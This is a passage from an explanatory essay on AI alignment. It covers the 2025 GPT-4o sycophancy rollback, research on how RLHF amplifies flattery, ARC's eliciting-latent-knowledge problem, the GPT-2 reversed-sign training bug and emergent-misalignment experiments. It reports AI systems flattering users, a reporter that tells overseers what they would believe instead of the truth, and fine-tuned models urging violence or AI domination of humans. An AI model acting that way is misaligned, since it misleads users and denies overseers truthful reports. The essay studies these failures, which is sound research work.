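The best-known case outside a laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably *sycophantic*: it agreed with or flattered users when it should have corrected them. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The company's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

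OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and to how recent the model's data were. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the favourable user data.

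This is close to the failure that Kumar and Garrabrant described, since OpenAI had trained the model on users' reactions and then used other users' reactions to decide whether it was ready. The testers applied a different standard, and their doubts proved justified. But the problem was easy to see once many people were using the model, and OpenAI recognised it within days. Although users approved of individual replies, people soon objected to the overall pattern. A fault that most people would miss even after weeks of use would be much more dangerous. OpenAI's account is an early assessment by the company responsible and gives no figures. OpenAI also made several changes at once, so the account cannot show how much the user feedback contributed.

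### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

A natural explanation for sycophancy is that raters like agreement and training passes this preference on to the model. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined 41,783 examples from three human preference datasets. They used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid.

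Raters slightly preferred agreement. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices, they preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

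The collections differed most where agreement would do harm. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This suggests developers can reduce sycophancy through their choice of raters and questions. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the three collections, so they could not say how much sycophancy each would produce.

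Even a small preference can grow during training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Consider a user who states a false belief. If optimisation is weak, the change in how often the model agrees is approximately

k · p(1 − p) · (r₁ − r₀)

where k is the strength of the optimisation, p is how often the original model agrees, and r₁ and r₀ are the average rewards for agreeing and for correcting the user. If the model agrees 20 per cent of the time, agreeing earns 0.5 more reward and k is 1, the rate rises by about 8 percentage points. If the model agrees only 1 per cent of the time, the rate rises by about half a point, because there are so few agreeing answers to reinforce. Under strong optimisation the average is a less reliable guide, since a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others.

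Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Answers that agreed earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Optimising for approval can therefore make a system more honest if the reward favours correction.

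These rewards may reflect errors by the reward models or by the people who supplied the data. Shapira and colleagues argue that the errors come from the people, and prove that an ideal reward model with unlimited data favours agreement exactly when raters do, on a suitable average. But the reward models they measured had limited data and may make errors that no rater shares.

They also derive a correction that subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop training from increasing sycophancy. They have not tested it, though they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The penalty relies on an automatic detector of agreement, and a system trained against it may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

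Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily help. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking schemes for 20 values such as empathy and supportiveness. One scheme rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even if the user was factually wrong. For each value, they trained versions of Llama 3.2, a small language model, with an AI judge that either emphasised the value or favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for the others. The difference had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they were likely to cause sycophancy. Values picked at random increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

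### Did the systems use a model of people?

A system can benefit from people's mistakes without representing their beliefs. Training may simply reinforce a feature that pleases them, such as a confident tone. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues, not the system, studied how evaluators check code. They built what they learned into the reward, so the system only had to pass two easy tests.

Wen and colleagues suggest that their programming model may have learned to predict evaluators' tests, because its incorrect programs passed tests that were not used in training. But the results can also be explained without such learning, since simple tests tend to resemble one another and a program that handles easy inputs will pass most of them.

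A system trained for approval may happen to find features that please people, or it may use an understanding of people that it gained from human writing. The difference hardly matters for an audit, since bad work passes more often in either case, but it matters a good deal for deciding what to remove. In the first case, keeping human writing out of the training data will not help as long as approval still determines the reward. In the second, the understanding will remain after developers stop training the system for approval. Researchers could try to tell the two apart by editing a system's internal representation of its evaluators, as Holmov and colleagues did with attributes of users, and seeing whether its wrong answers became less convincing. None of the experiments described here did this.

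Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closest to testing how models use information about a person. They gave 14 language models 3,298 messages, each written for a particular fictional user and meant to draw inappropriate agreement, with or without a one-paragraph profile of that user. Placing the user's profile directly before the message raised the average rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the extra text alone does not explain the increase.

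The models were clearly using information about the user, perhaps to please the user or perhaps because the profile made the user's claim seem more plausible. Without a profile, they still agreed inappropriately an average of 14 per cent of the time with users who seemed open to disagreement, and 34 per cent of the time with users who did not. They had learned to respond to people in general during training, and deleting the profile does not undo that.

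### The missing comparison

To measure the harm done by human model information, researchers would need to compare a system that has it with an equally capable system that does not. Wen and colleagues ran a partial version of this comparison by retraining their models with rewards only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. They then had people evaluate the outputs for 160 questions.

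Correctness improved this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' tendency to accept wrong outputs increased much less than with the original rewards. In question answering, people often said they were unsure, because the training had not made the model's explanations more persuasive. In programming, their confidence better predicted whether the code worked.

This supports the view that approval-based rewards caused much of the original effect. It does not show how a system without human models would have performed, because both versions started from language models trained on human writing, and the question-answering model had also learned to imitate human arguments. The researchers also needed to know the right answers in advance, and developers of a transit system don't have them.

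A full comparison would need two equally skilled systems, one of them trained without human writing or human feedback. The same inspectors would then review bad designs from both. Matching the systems' skill would be hard with language models, which get most of their skill from human writing. It might be easier in a field such as circuit design, where a system can learn from simulations and people can still misjudge its designs.

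## Predicting what a person would say instead of reporting what is true

Inspectors would catch more bad designs if the system that produced the designs truthfully answered questions about their faults. People can only reward answers they can check, so training a system to do this is hard for the same reason that inspection is hard. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the most exact account of what might go wrong. The problem it describes, usually called ELK after the title's initials, is how to train a system to report facts that it relies on for its own predictions but that people cannot observe.

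### The SmartVault

Their example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. It has a camera and a large number of devices for stopping robbers, which are too complicated for the owner to operate. An AI operates them instead, as follows:

1. A *predictor* takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and produces a video of what the camera will show next if the vault carries them out.
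2. People watch some of these predicted videos and judge how good the outcome looks.
3. Developers train another model to predict those judgements.
4. A search procedure tries many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted video should please people.

The model in step 3 is an explicit human model, and the search in step 4 optimises for the approval that this model predicts. Some sequences of actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might trap the robber, while another might let the robber swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture. If both result in a video of a diamond on its pedestal, they get the same score.

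The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to rely on it, because a capable enough system might find a way around any set of sensors. They also do not want the owner to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

The developers would rather ask the system what is happening. If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a theft, it must represent the tampering. So they add a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" With an honest reporter, people could reject any plan for which the answer was no, even if they didn't understand how the theft would work.

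To train the reporter, the developers have a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is obvious on the video. People answer questions about what happened, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. The developers hope the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI does things that people cannot follow.

### Two Bayes nets and two reporters

To see whether this hope is justified, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with *Bayes nets*. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities that specify how each variable depends on the ones that point to it. A small one might have an arrow from "a robber enters" to "the diamond is gone", and another from there to "the camera shows an empty pedestal". Someone who sees an empty pedestal on camera can work backwards through the net and conclude that a robber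 probably entered. This kind of calculation is called inference.

The two nets can describe the same world in different terms. A person's net might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A simple rule connects them by searching the points for the diamond and then checking which of the person's categories covers that place.

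A reporter that applies such rules is a *direct translator*. It puts what the predictor has inferred about the world into human terms. A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them.

A post on the same problem, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, gives a formula for how an ideal person would answer a question q:

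Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here s is a possible history of the world, O(s) is what the person would observe in that history, and ω is what they did observe. P gives the person's probabilities for each history after seeing ω. A human simulator calculates this answer. A direct translator would replace P with the predictor's own probabilities, translated into the person's terms.

The formula also shows why a human simulator is no use as an independent check: its answer depends only on the question and on what people can already see. Given the actions and the video, its answer therefore has zero mutual information with the true state of the vault. It might save people some thinking, but a transit inspector who asked it whether a timetable would still work if a train broke down would only get the conclusion a careful inspector would have reached anyway.

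The table shows how each reporter would answer the question of whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

| What happens | Training label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view of the camera | No | No | No |
| A robber leaves a copy, and the labeller misses a visible clue | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |
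| After training, a robber leaves a perfect copy | None | No | Yes |

Training adjusts a network to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how far its answers are from the labels. When people judge correctly, as they do with the untouched diamond and the open theft, both reporters match every label and have the same loss, so reducing the loss does not select for the honest one. The two reporters give different answers about the perfect copy, but nobody can supply a correct label for that case.

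### Labelling errors

When people make predictable mistakes, the human simulator fits their labels better than the direct translator does. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and make 20 such mistakes. The direct translator will disagree with those 20 labels, while a simulator that reproduces the mistakes will disagree with none. Random mistakes do not give the simulator this advantage, because it cannot predict them.

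*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one the system itself considers most probable, and a *robustly capable* system as one that does as well as possible on its training objective however conditions change. It proves that if the evaluators make mistakes during training that a system can learn, every robustly capable system will say what the evaluators believe instead of answering honestly. However, real networks seldom reach the best possible score, and one that fell slightly short could still be honest.

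Christiano and colleagues think developers could deal with labelling errors in several ways. They could count an answer as wrong only when a person is confident that another answer is better. They could train an AI critic to point out how the labeller might be mistaken, or find the few examples that push the reporter most strongly towards simulating the labeller and recheck them. If 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should be tolerable. But all of this assumes that training would pick the direct translator if the labels were perfect.

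Friedl and colleagues prove that perfect labels do not guarantee a system that reports what is true. In their example, a system learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the system may learn to predict what the engineer would say, and the difference will appear only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Their theorem covers any training method that does not favor one system over another when both do equally well in training. It shows that such a method cannot guarantee an honest system, which is a weaker result than the paper's title suggests. Actual training methods, however, tend to find some solutions more readily than others.

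### The instrumental policy

Christiano had already described a broader version of the problem in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. He imagined training an AI to make money for him and to answer questions about the world, such as why Alice had just wired $1,000 to his bank account. Under the *intended policy*, the AI answers as honestly as it can. Under the *instrumental policy*, it gives whatever answers get a low loss. If the developers reward it for matching human answers, it predicts human answers. If they reward something else, it gives whatever answers score well on that, so changing the loss function is not enough to solve the problem.

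Christiano gave two reasons why training might produce the instrumental policy. First, the training data may contain predictable errors. Second, an AI whose main task already involves predicting people can reuse that ability to answer questions, but it might have to learn separately how to put its own view of the world into words.

The point about reuse supports Kumar and Garrabrant's concern, because information about people can make dishonest answers easier to learn. In a later post, Christiano considered hiding this information from the system as a response. But Christiano and colleagues came to see reuse as the lesser difficulty. Even if the predictor contained no model of people, the reporter could build one from the labels, and doing so might still be simpler than learning to translate honestly.

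### Training on richer data

Christiano and colleagues search for a solution by playing a game. A *builder* proposes a training method, and a *breaker* describes a situation in which the method could produce a human simulator. The builder first looks for examples that a simulator would get wrong.

Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. The camera might have 100 software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90, and wrongly concludes that nobody tampered with anything. A reporter that simulates the observer will get this example wrong. But a better simulator could check all 100 weaknesses, as an extremely thorough person would, and match the operator's labels. It would still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors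 no human knows.

AI assistants might teach people about transistors so that they could stage and label such attacks too. The breaker objects that training assistants to give such explanations could take too much compute. Developers train networks by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments that each reduce the loss. This can produce accurate predictions without any explanation of them. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold might take much less compute to train than one that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. With limited compute, developers could therefore end up with a predictor that uses information the assistants could not explain to anyone. A reporter could then match all the labels by simulating a person who had received the best help available.

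The builder's most speculative idea, *imitative generalization*, is to search directly for the changes to the human Bayes net that would let people predict best, then have people adopt them. The breaker supposes that the best net has no variables for diamonds or robbers. People who used it would predict the video very well but would no longer know how to answer the question about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this an *ontology mismatch*, meaning that the system and the people describe the world in different basic terms.

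### Penalising the human simulator

If better data cannot distinguish the two reporters, developers could examine how a reporter arrives at its answers and add a loss term that penalizes the simulator more than the other reporter.

Developers might start by penalising complexity. A human simulator, which answers as a person would, has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator, which reports what the predictor knows, only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor's neural network. But translation can become more complicated as the predictor's way of describing the world moves further from the human one. The human model stays the same size, so the penalty could end up favouring the simulator.

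Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. People in this world see only the total number of live cells in each large block, and think in terms of objects that move, flicker or collide. The predictor keeps track of every cell. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so objects with twice as many cells take twice as much storage. A simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly with object size, so it can be simpler than the translator if the objects are large enough.

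A penalty on computing time looks more promising. A simulator must do inference in the human net even for a single question, but a translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. In the breaker's counterexample, the predictor's net has about 10 trillion variables, and most answers depend on a great many of them, so looking up their values could take longer than simulating a person if the training questions require only easy inferences from the person. Christiano and colleagues admit that this leaves more hope than their earlier counterexamples, because someone might find training questions that make simulation very slow.

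Developers could also penalise reporters that wait until late in the predictor's calculation to answer. An honest reporter can say that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out that the robber takes it. A simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out what the video will show. The breaker imagines a robber who first rigs the camera to show a diamond whatever happens, and only later decides whether to steal the real one. The predictor can then tell what people will believe before it can tell whether the diamond is safe, so the simulator can answer sooner than the honest reporter.

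Another idea is to compare the reporter's answers across many videos. Describing tampering when it is visible but not in an almost identical case where it is hidden would be suspicious. However, a bad reporter could learn to give answers that pass any consistency check people know how to apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way to do this and that it will sometimes take little computation, but they call the argument "very far from watertight".

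In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for proposals that could survive all the counterexamples it had published. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*. One winner, Sam Marks, suggested penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly. For example, a robber might put a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, a little faster in each of a series of robberies. A human simulator would report each theft until the screen went up fast enough to fall between two frames of the video, and would then suddenly report that the diamond was safe. A direct translator would give much the same answer throughout.

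ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its view of the world as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes what the predictor has stored, but it can completely change the sentence's meaning. An honest reporter would then have to change its answer abruptly, and might receive a larger penalty than the simulator.

### Will training find the honest answer anyway?

These counterexamples describe possible situations but give no estimate of how likely those situations are. Someone could accept every one and still expect ordinary training to produce an honest reporter. Christiano found that many machine learning researchers who were optimistic about alignment expected something like this, because answering as well as you can seems simpler to learn than predicting what somebody else would say. The Alignment Research Center itself wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that such situations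 "may or may not come up in practice".

Christiano and colleagues reply that a method that works for AI at about the human level might fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and too little time to develop another. They therefore want a method that works however capable the system becomes and whatever it learns. They agree that no real network will reason purely with a Bayes net, but they think real networks probably do some reasoning of this kind, and they see no reason why a messier system would be easier to make honest. They add that they can test many methods on paper in the time one experiment would take.

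This is a good argument for continuing to look for a better method, but it is not evidence that training usually produces human simulators. Christiano and colleagues do not claim that the problem is insoluble, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 per cent.

### Evidence from trained models

Early experiments gave the optimists some support. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained strong language models on labels produced by weaker ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the strong models avoided some of the weak models' mistakes but not all of them. A perfect simulator of a weak model would have copied every mistake it could predict. The strong models did better if they first had unsupervised training related to the task. This suggests that a network is more likely to learn the right concept from flawed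 labels if it already represents that concept prominently.

Other researchers have deliberately trained models to answer incorrectly while retaining the correct answers. *MechELK* (2026) describes a test that uses 1,200 factual questions and such "quirky" models to measure how often the correct answer can be recovered from a model's internal activity. The test does not measure whether ordinary feedback would have led a model to hide the correct answer.

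Another test in *MechELK* uses TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on which models trained on human text tend to give false answers. These false answers are closer to the failure in the SmartVault, since the model may be repeating what people would say, but it may also not know the truth.

Harris and colleagues studied flawed feedback in a setting where the truth is easy to work out. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, one-digit addition problems together with a user's answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was.

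If the suggestibility values were evenly spread, an honest model and one that always agreed would have earned the same basic reward on average. This is the same kind of tie as in the SmartVault, and training did not resolve it in favour of honesty. The model was already sycophantic before training, with a false agreement rate of 47.4 per cent, and the rate averaged 47.9 per cent afterwards.

The researchers then repeated the training with a label in each prompt that described the evaluator's suggestibility. Afterwards, they tested the model with a label for an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, which it had never seen in training. The results were averages over nine runs:

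| | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with randomly shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

In six of the nine runs with correct labels, the model learned to adjust its answers to the evaluator, and in the other three it remained sycophantic. Shuffled labels led to no improvement, so the extra text alone does not explain the result.

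Harris and colleagues also tested the method on political bias, where it only partly offset the effect of the flawed training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on deliberately slanted answers, with or without labels that identified the slant, and then asked it for unbiased answers. The model scored 82.0 per cent for even-handedness before this training, 49.8 per cent after training without the labels, and 64.8 per cent after training with them. This experiment is less relevant to ELK than the one on addition, because an AI judge gave the scores and even-handedness is not a hidden fact about the world.

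The successful addition runs show that a model can give better answers than its usual training brings out, but not that it became a direct translator. The model learned to give the answer that the evaluator described in the prompt would reward, which is much closer to the instrumental policy. The researchers then described a better evaluator. This can work for addition because it is easy to predict what a strict marker would accept. In the SmartVault, the ideal evaluator would have to know everything the predictor knows. A model that had learned only from human evaluators might instead predict the verdict of a very careful person watching the video, and a perfect copy would still fool that person.

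## How a fault can turn knowledge of people against them

Overfitting to human approval can happen even if every part of a system works as its developers intended. Perverse use starts when developers mistakenly build or train something other than what they meant to, and the harm it does depends on its knowledge of people. People may never notice that a system has overfitted, because they like its work, but the results of perverse use can horrify them immediately.

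### The argument from bugs

The argument from bugs in *Thoughts on Human Models* applies even if the theory behind an AGI is sound, because developers can implement it wrongly through a programming error or confusion about what they are doing. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The first AGI will probably differ somewhat from its intended design.
2. A system's behaviour depends on what it knows.
3. An error changes that dependence in ways nobody planned.
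4. If the system knows about human preferences, its faulty behaviour can depend on them.
5. Faulty behaviour that depends on human preferences seems more dangerous than faulty behaviour that does not.

Kumar and Garrabrant picture all possible versions of the system, arranged by how closely they resemble the intended design. Developers cannot be sure of hitting the design exactly, so they should want every version near it to be safe. This can be hard to achieve. For example, typing a minus instead of a plus changes a single character, but the resulting program seeks out whatever the intended one would avoid.

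Suppose a system chooses the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans, and the plans' value to people follows a bell curve. The table shows the chosen plan's average value, in standard deviations above or below the average plan.

| Correlation between the system's objective and value to people | Objective as intended | Sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.2 | −3.2 |
| 0.5 | +1.6 | −1.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The information that lets the system find one of the best plans also lets it find one of the worst. In this example, pursuing an objective unrelated to people, such as solving abstract puzzles, doesn't help them, but reversing it doesn't harm them either.

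However, the gains and losses in the table are equal, so the information would do more harm than good on average only if the sign were wrong more than half the time. Someone who prefers a system without the information must believe that the worst outcomes are much worse than the best ones are good, or that the system could be nearly as useful without it.

Kumar and Garrabrant describe three ways such faults could do harm: the system might have the wrong objective, outsiders might threaten what it values, or it might manipulate people.

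### The reversed sign in GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI accidentally reversed a sign in its training code. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy style. Labellers chose the best of four continuations for each passage, and about 5,000 choices were enough to train a useful reward model.

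Rewarding the score alone would have led to incoherent text, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score for continuation y of passage x, π is the probability that the model being trained writes y, ρ is the probability that the original model writes it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The labellers judged style, and the researchers relied mainly on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

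While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues say that this would usually produce incoherent text. If the sign of the whole expression R changes, the penalty becomes a bonus for writing things the original model would almost never write. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals cancelled out for that term, and the model was in effect maximising

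−r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

It still had to write like the original model, but now earned more for continuations that the labellers would have rated worse.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose β is 0.5 and the original model writes three kinds of continuation: happy ones that score 2, neutral ones that score 0, and sexually explicit ones that score −4. With the correct sign, the best possible model writes each continuation with probability proportional to ρ(y|x)e^(r/β). If only the score's sign is reversed, the exponent becomes −r/β.

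| Continuation | Original model | Trained as intended | Trained with the score reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 30% | 95.9% | 0.1% |
| Neutral | 69.9% | 4.1% | 19.0% |
| Sexually explicit | 0.1% | less than 0.1% | 80.9% |

Gibberish that the original model would write once in a trillion times stays extremely rare in both cases, because the formula multiplies by that tiny probability. If the whole of R were reversed, training would favor gibberish. A model that always wrote one such string, with a score of 0, would get about 13.8, while one that always wrote explicit text would get about 7.5.

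The real model did turn to sexually explicit text. Labellers had instructions to treat such text as strongly negative and not to choose it even if it was cheerful. The reward model learned this rule, but the reversed sign meant that the language model was rewarded for breaking it. The language model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when continuing an innocent passage.

The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) calls the result "maximally bad output" and suggests a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which workers pull to stop a production line. It would have let any labeller halt the training.

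This is a clear case of perverse use, because the model could be trained toward what people found most offensive only with information they had supplied. If the reward had been for long sentences, the same bug would have produced short ones. The harm was slight, and anyone who read the output could tell something had gone wrong.

### Could a reversed sign cause a catastrophe?

The GPT-2 bug prompted an online discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, about whether an AGI could fail in the same way with far worse results. One participant put the probability near zero because, to make people's lives as bad as possible, the AGI would need a correct description of what is good for them, and almost everything else about it would have to work perfectly.

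Another participant argued that developers would notice the error and switch the system off. They put the chance below one in a million that a system that started with no knowledge and trained on a reversed objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed. In their experience, systems trained with a reversed objective usually fail to learn anything. A third participant was less reassured, because a major AI company had already made this mistake with an important system. They thought an extra hour or so of checking the code could have prevented it.

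The participant who gave the one-in-a-million estimate thought the danger would be greater if developers inserted a goal into a system that already knew a lot about the world and would take the goal literally, but doubted anyone would build AGI that way. Modern language models, like GPT-2, fit part of this description because they already know a lot when reinforcement learning begins. But their behaviour changes over many steps of reinforcement learning, not all at once from reading a goal, so developers can spot a reversed objective early if they check.

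A smaller reversal would be harder to spot. Suppose the transit system's objective had ten parts, and only the one for wheelchair access had the wrong sign. The designs might look good overall while putting stations with lifts as far as possible from the people who need them. An inspector who saw one badly placed lift would probably think it was an oversight.

### Threats from outsiders

A system with a correct objective can still cause harm if its security is poor. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that if a system accurately represents what people value and acts to protect it, outsiders can gain by threatening those values. For example, someone could threaten to poison a city's water supply unless the AI running its power grid gives them control of the grid. An AI whose only objective was solving puzzles would have no reason to give in, so there would be little point in making the threat.

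Suppose the poisoning would cost people 100 units of welfare and handing over the grid would cost them 10. A system that minimises the expected loss from this one threat will give in if it thinks the outsider is more than 10 per cent likely to carry out the threat. Outsiders who know this have a reason to keep making threats. A system known never to give in would attract fewer threats, but people would suffer whenever someone carried one out anyway.

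This danger depends more on the system's objective than on its knowledge. A system that understood human preferences perfectly but gave them no weight would be just as unresponsive as the puzzle solver. Isolation would remove the danger, but so would a narrow enough objective. Neither would protect the system's operators. An outsider who cannot pressure the AI can still threaten them, because they do care whether someone poisons the water. Keeping human values out of the system therefore helps most when the system controls things that its operators cannot easily hand over themselves.

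### Emergent misalignment

Training faults other than reversed signs can also make a model behave maliciously. In early 2025, researchers found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many unrelated situations. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original experiment and several newer ones in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant always replied with insecure code without mentioning the flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar tasks. But it also gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It claimed that AI should enslave humans,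 and suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband should hire a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50 per cent of the time after fine-tuning.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues compared the insecure-code models with three kinds of control. They trained some models on secure code and others to comply with harmful requests. They trained a third group on the same insecure code, but with prompts in which the user asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. None of the controls became misaligned in the same way, and this held over ten training runs for the insecure-code models and six for each control. The researchers concluded that the assistant's apparent intent may matter more than the code itself.

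The effect can also occur without training on code. In a newer experiment, Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and had it continue 14,927 sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences, with the instruction removed. The sequences often included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, most often when the researchers used a format like that of the training data. Models trained on sequences from an ordinary or helpful assistant gave almost none.

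Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

### Why narrow training has broad effects

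One explanation is that many kinds of bad behaviour share features inside the network, so training that strengthens one kind strengthens others too. Betley and colleagues cite work that found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active after training on insecure code, including on prompts unrelated to code. Separately fine-tuned models also develop similar patterns of activity associated with misalignment. But *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that this leaves open whether the same components produce the behaviour each time.

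The title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. This cannot fully explain the misalignment, because Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, which had not had such training, and it too became misaligned. It gave misaligned answers at a higher rate than the corresponding assistant model, but the comparison is uncertain because the base model answered every question with code, which made misaligned answers hard to distinguish from insecure code.

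Broad misalignment may also be easier for a model to learn than narrow misalignment. For example, learning to be malicious in general may be simpler than learning to be malicious only when writing code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) attributes this argument to Soligo and colleagues.

Some of the effect may come from quirks of the training data and tests. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor features of the data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that misalignment varied a lot between questions. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answer would be afterwards, which suggests that fine-tuning draws on associations the model already had.

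These explanations are compatible. Fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training and strengthen a malicious persona at the same time, and details of the data could affect how far each change spreads.

### Is it the same failure?

Emergent misalignment fits the definition of perverse use if the harmful behaviour depends on what the model has learned about people. The control experiment with requested insecure code is the best evidence that it does. The replies in both datasets contained the same code, but the reasons someone might have had for writing it differed. A model trained on a lot of human writing has learned that a person who secretly gives a customer dangerous code probably has bad intentions, and that a teacher who shares the same code with a class probably does not. The number sequences also support this explanation, because 666 is sinister only through human associations.

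But the models may not have reasoned about intentions. From the prompts that asked for insecure code, they could simply have learned to write it when asked, which would leave their other behaviour unchanged. The number sequences could have contained other traces of the model that wrote them.

In the experiment with financial advice, the misaligned model scored 46.2 per cent on a test of honesty, compared with 56.3 per cent before fine-tuning. The researchers then steered it towards honesty by adding a pattern of activity taken from the original model. Two versions of this method raised its score to 79.4 and 74.6 per cent. That the pattern still worked is some evidence that the fine-tuned model had kept the original's internal representation of honesty while behaving less honestly. This is what we would expect from Kumar and Garrabrant's argument, since the fault changed how the model used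 what it knew.

Emergent misalignment also differs from the GPT-2 case. The reversed sign consistently pushed GPT-2 toward a single target. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at a goal, and their GPT-4o model gave aligned answers most of the time. There was no bug in the training code either. The models learned exactly what the data contained, and the fault was in what else they learned from it.

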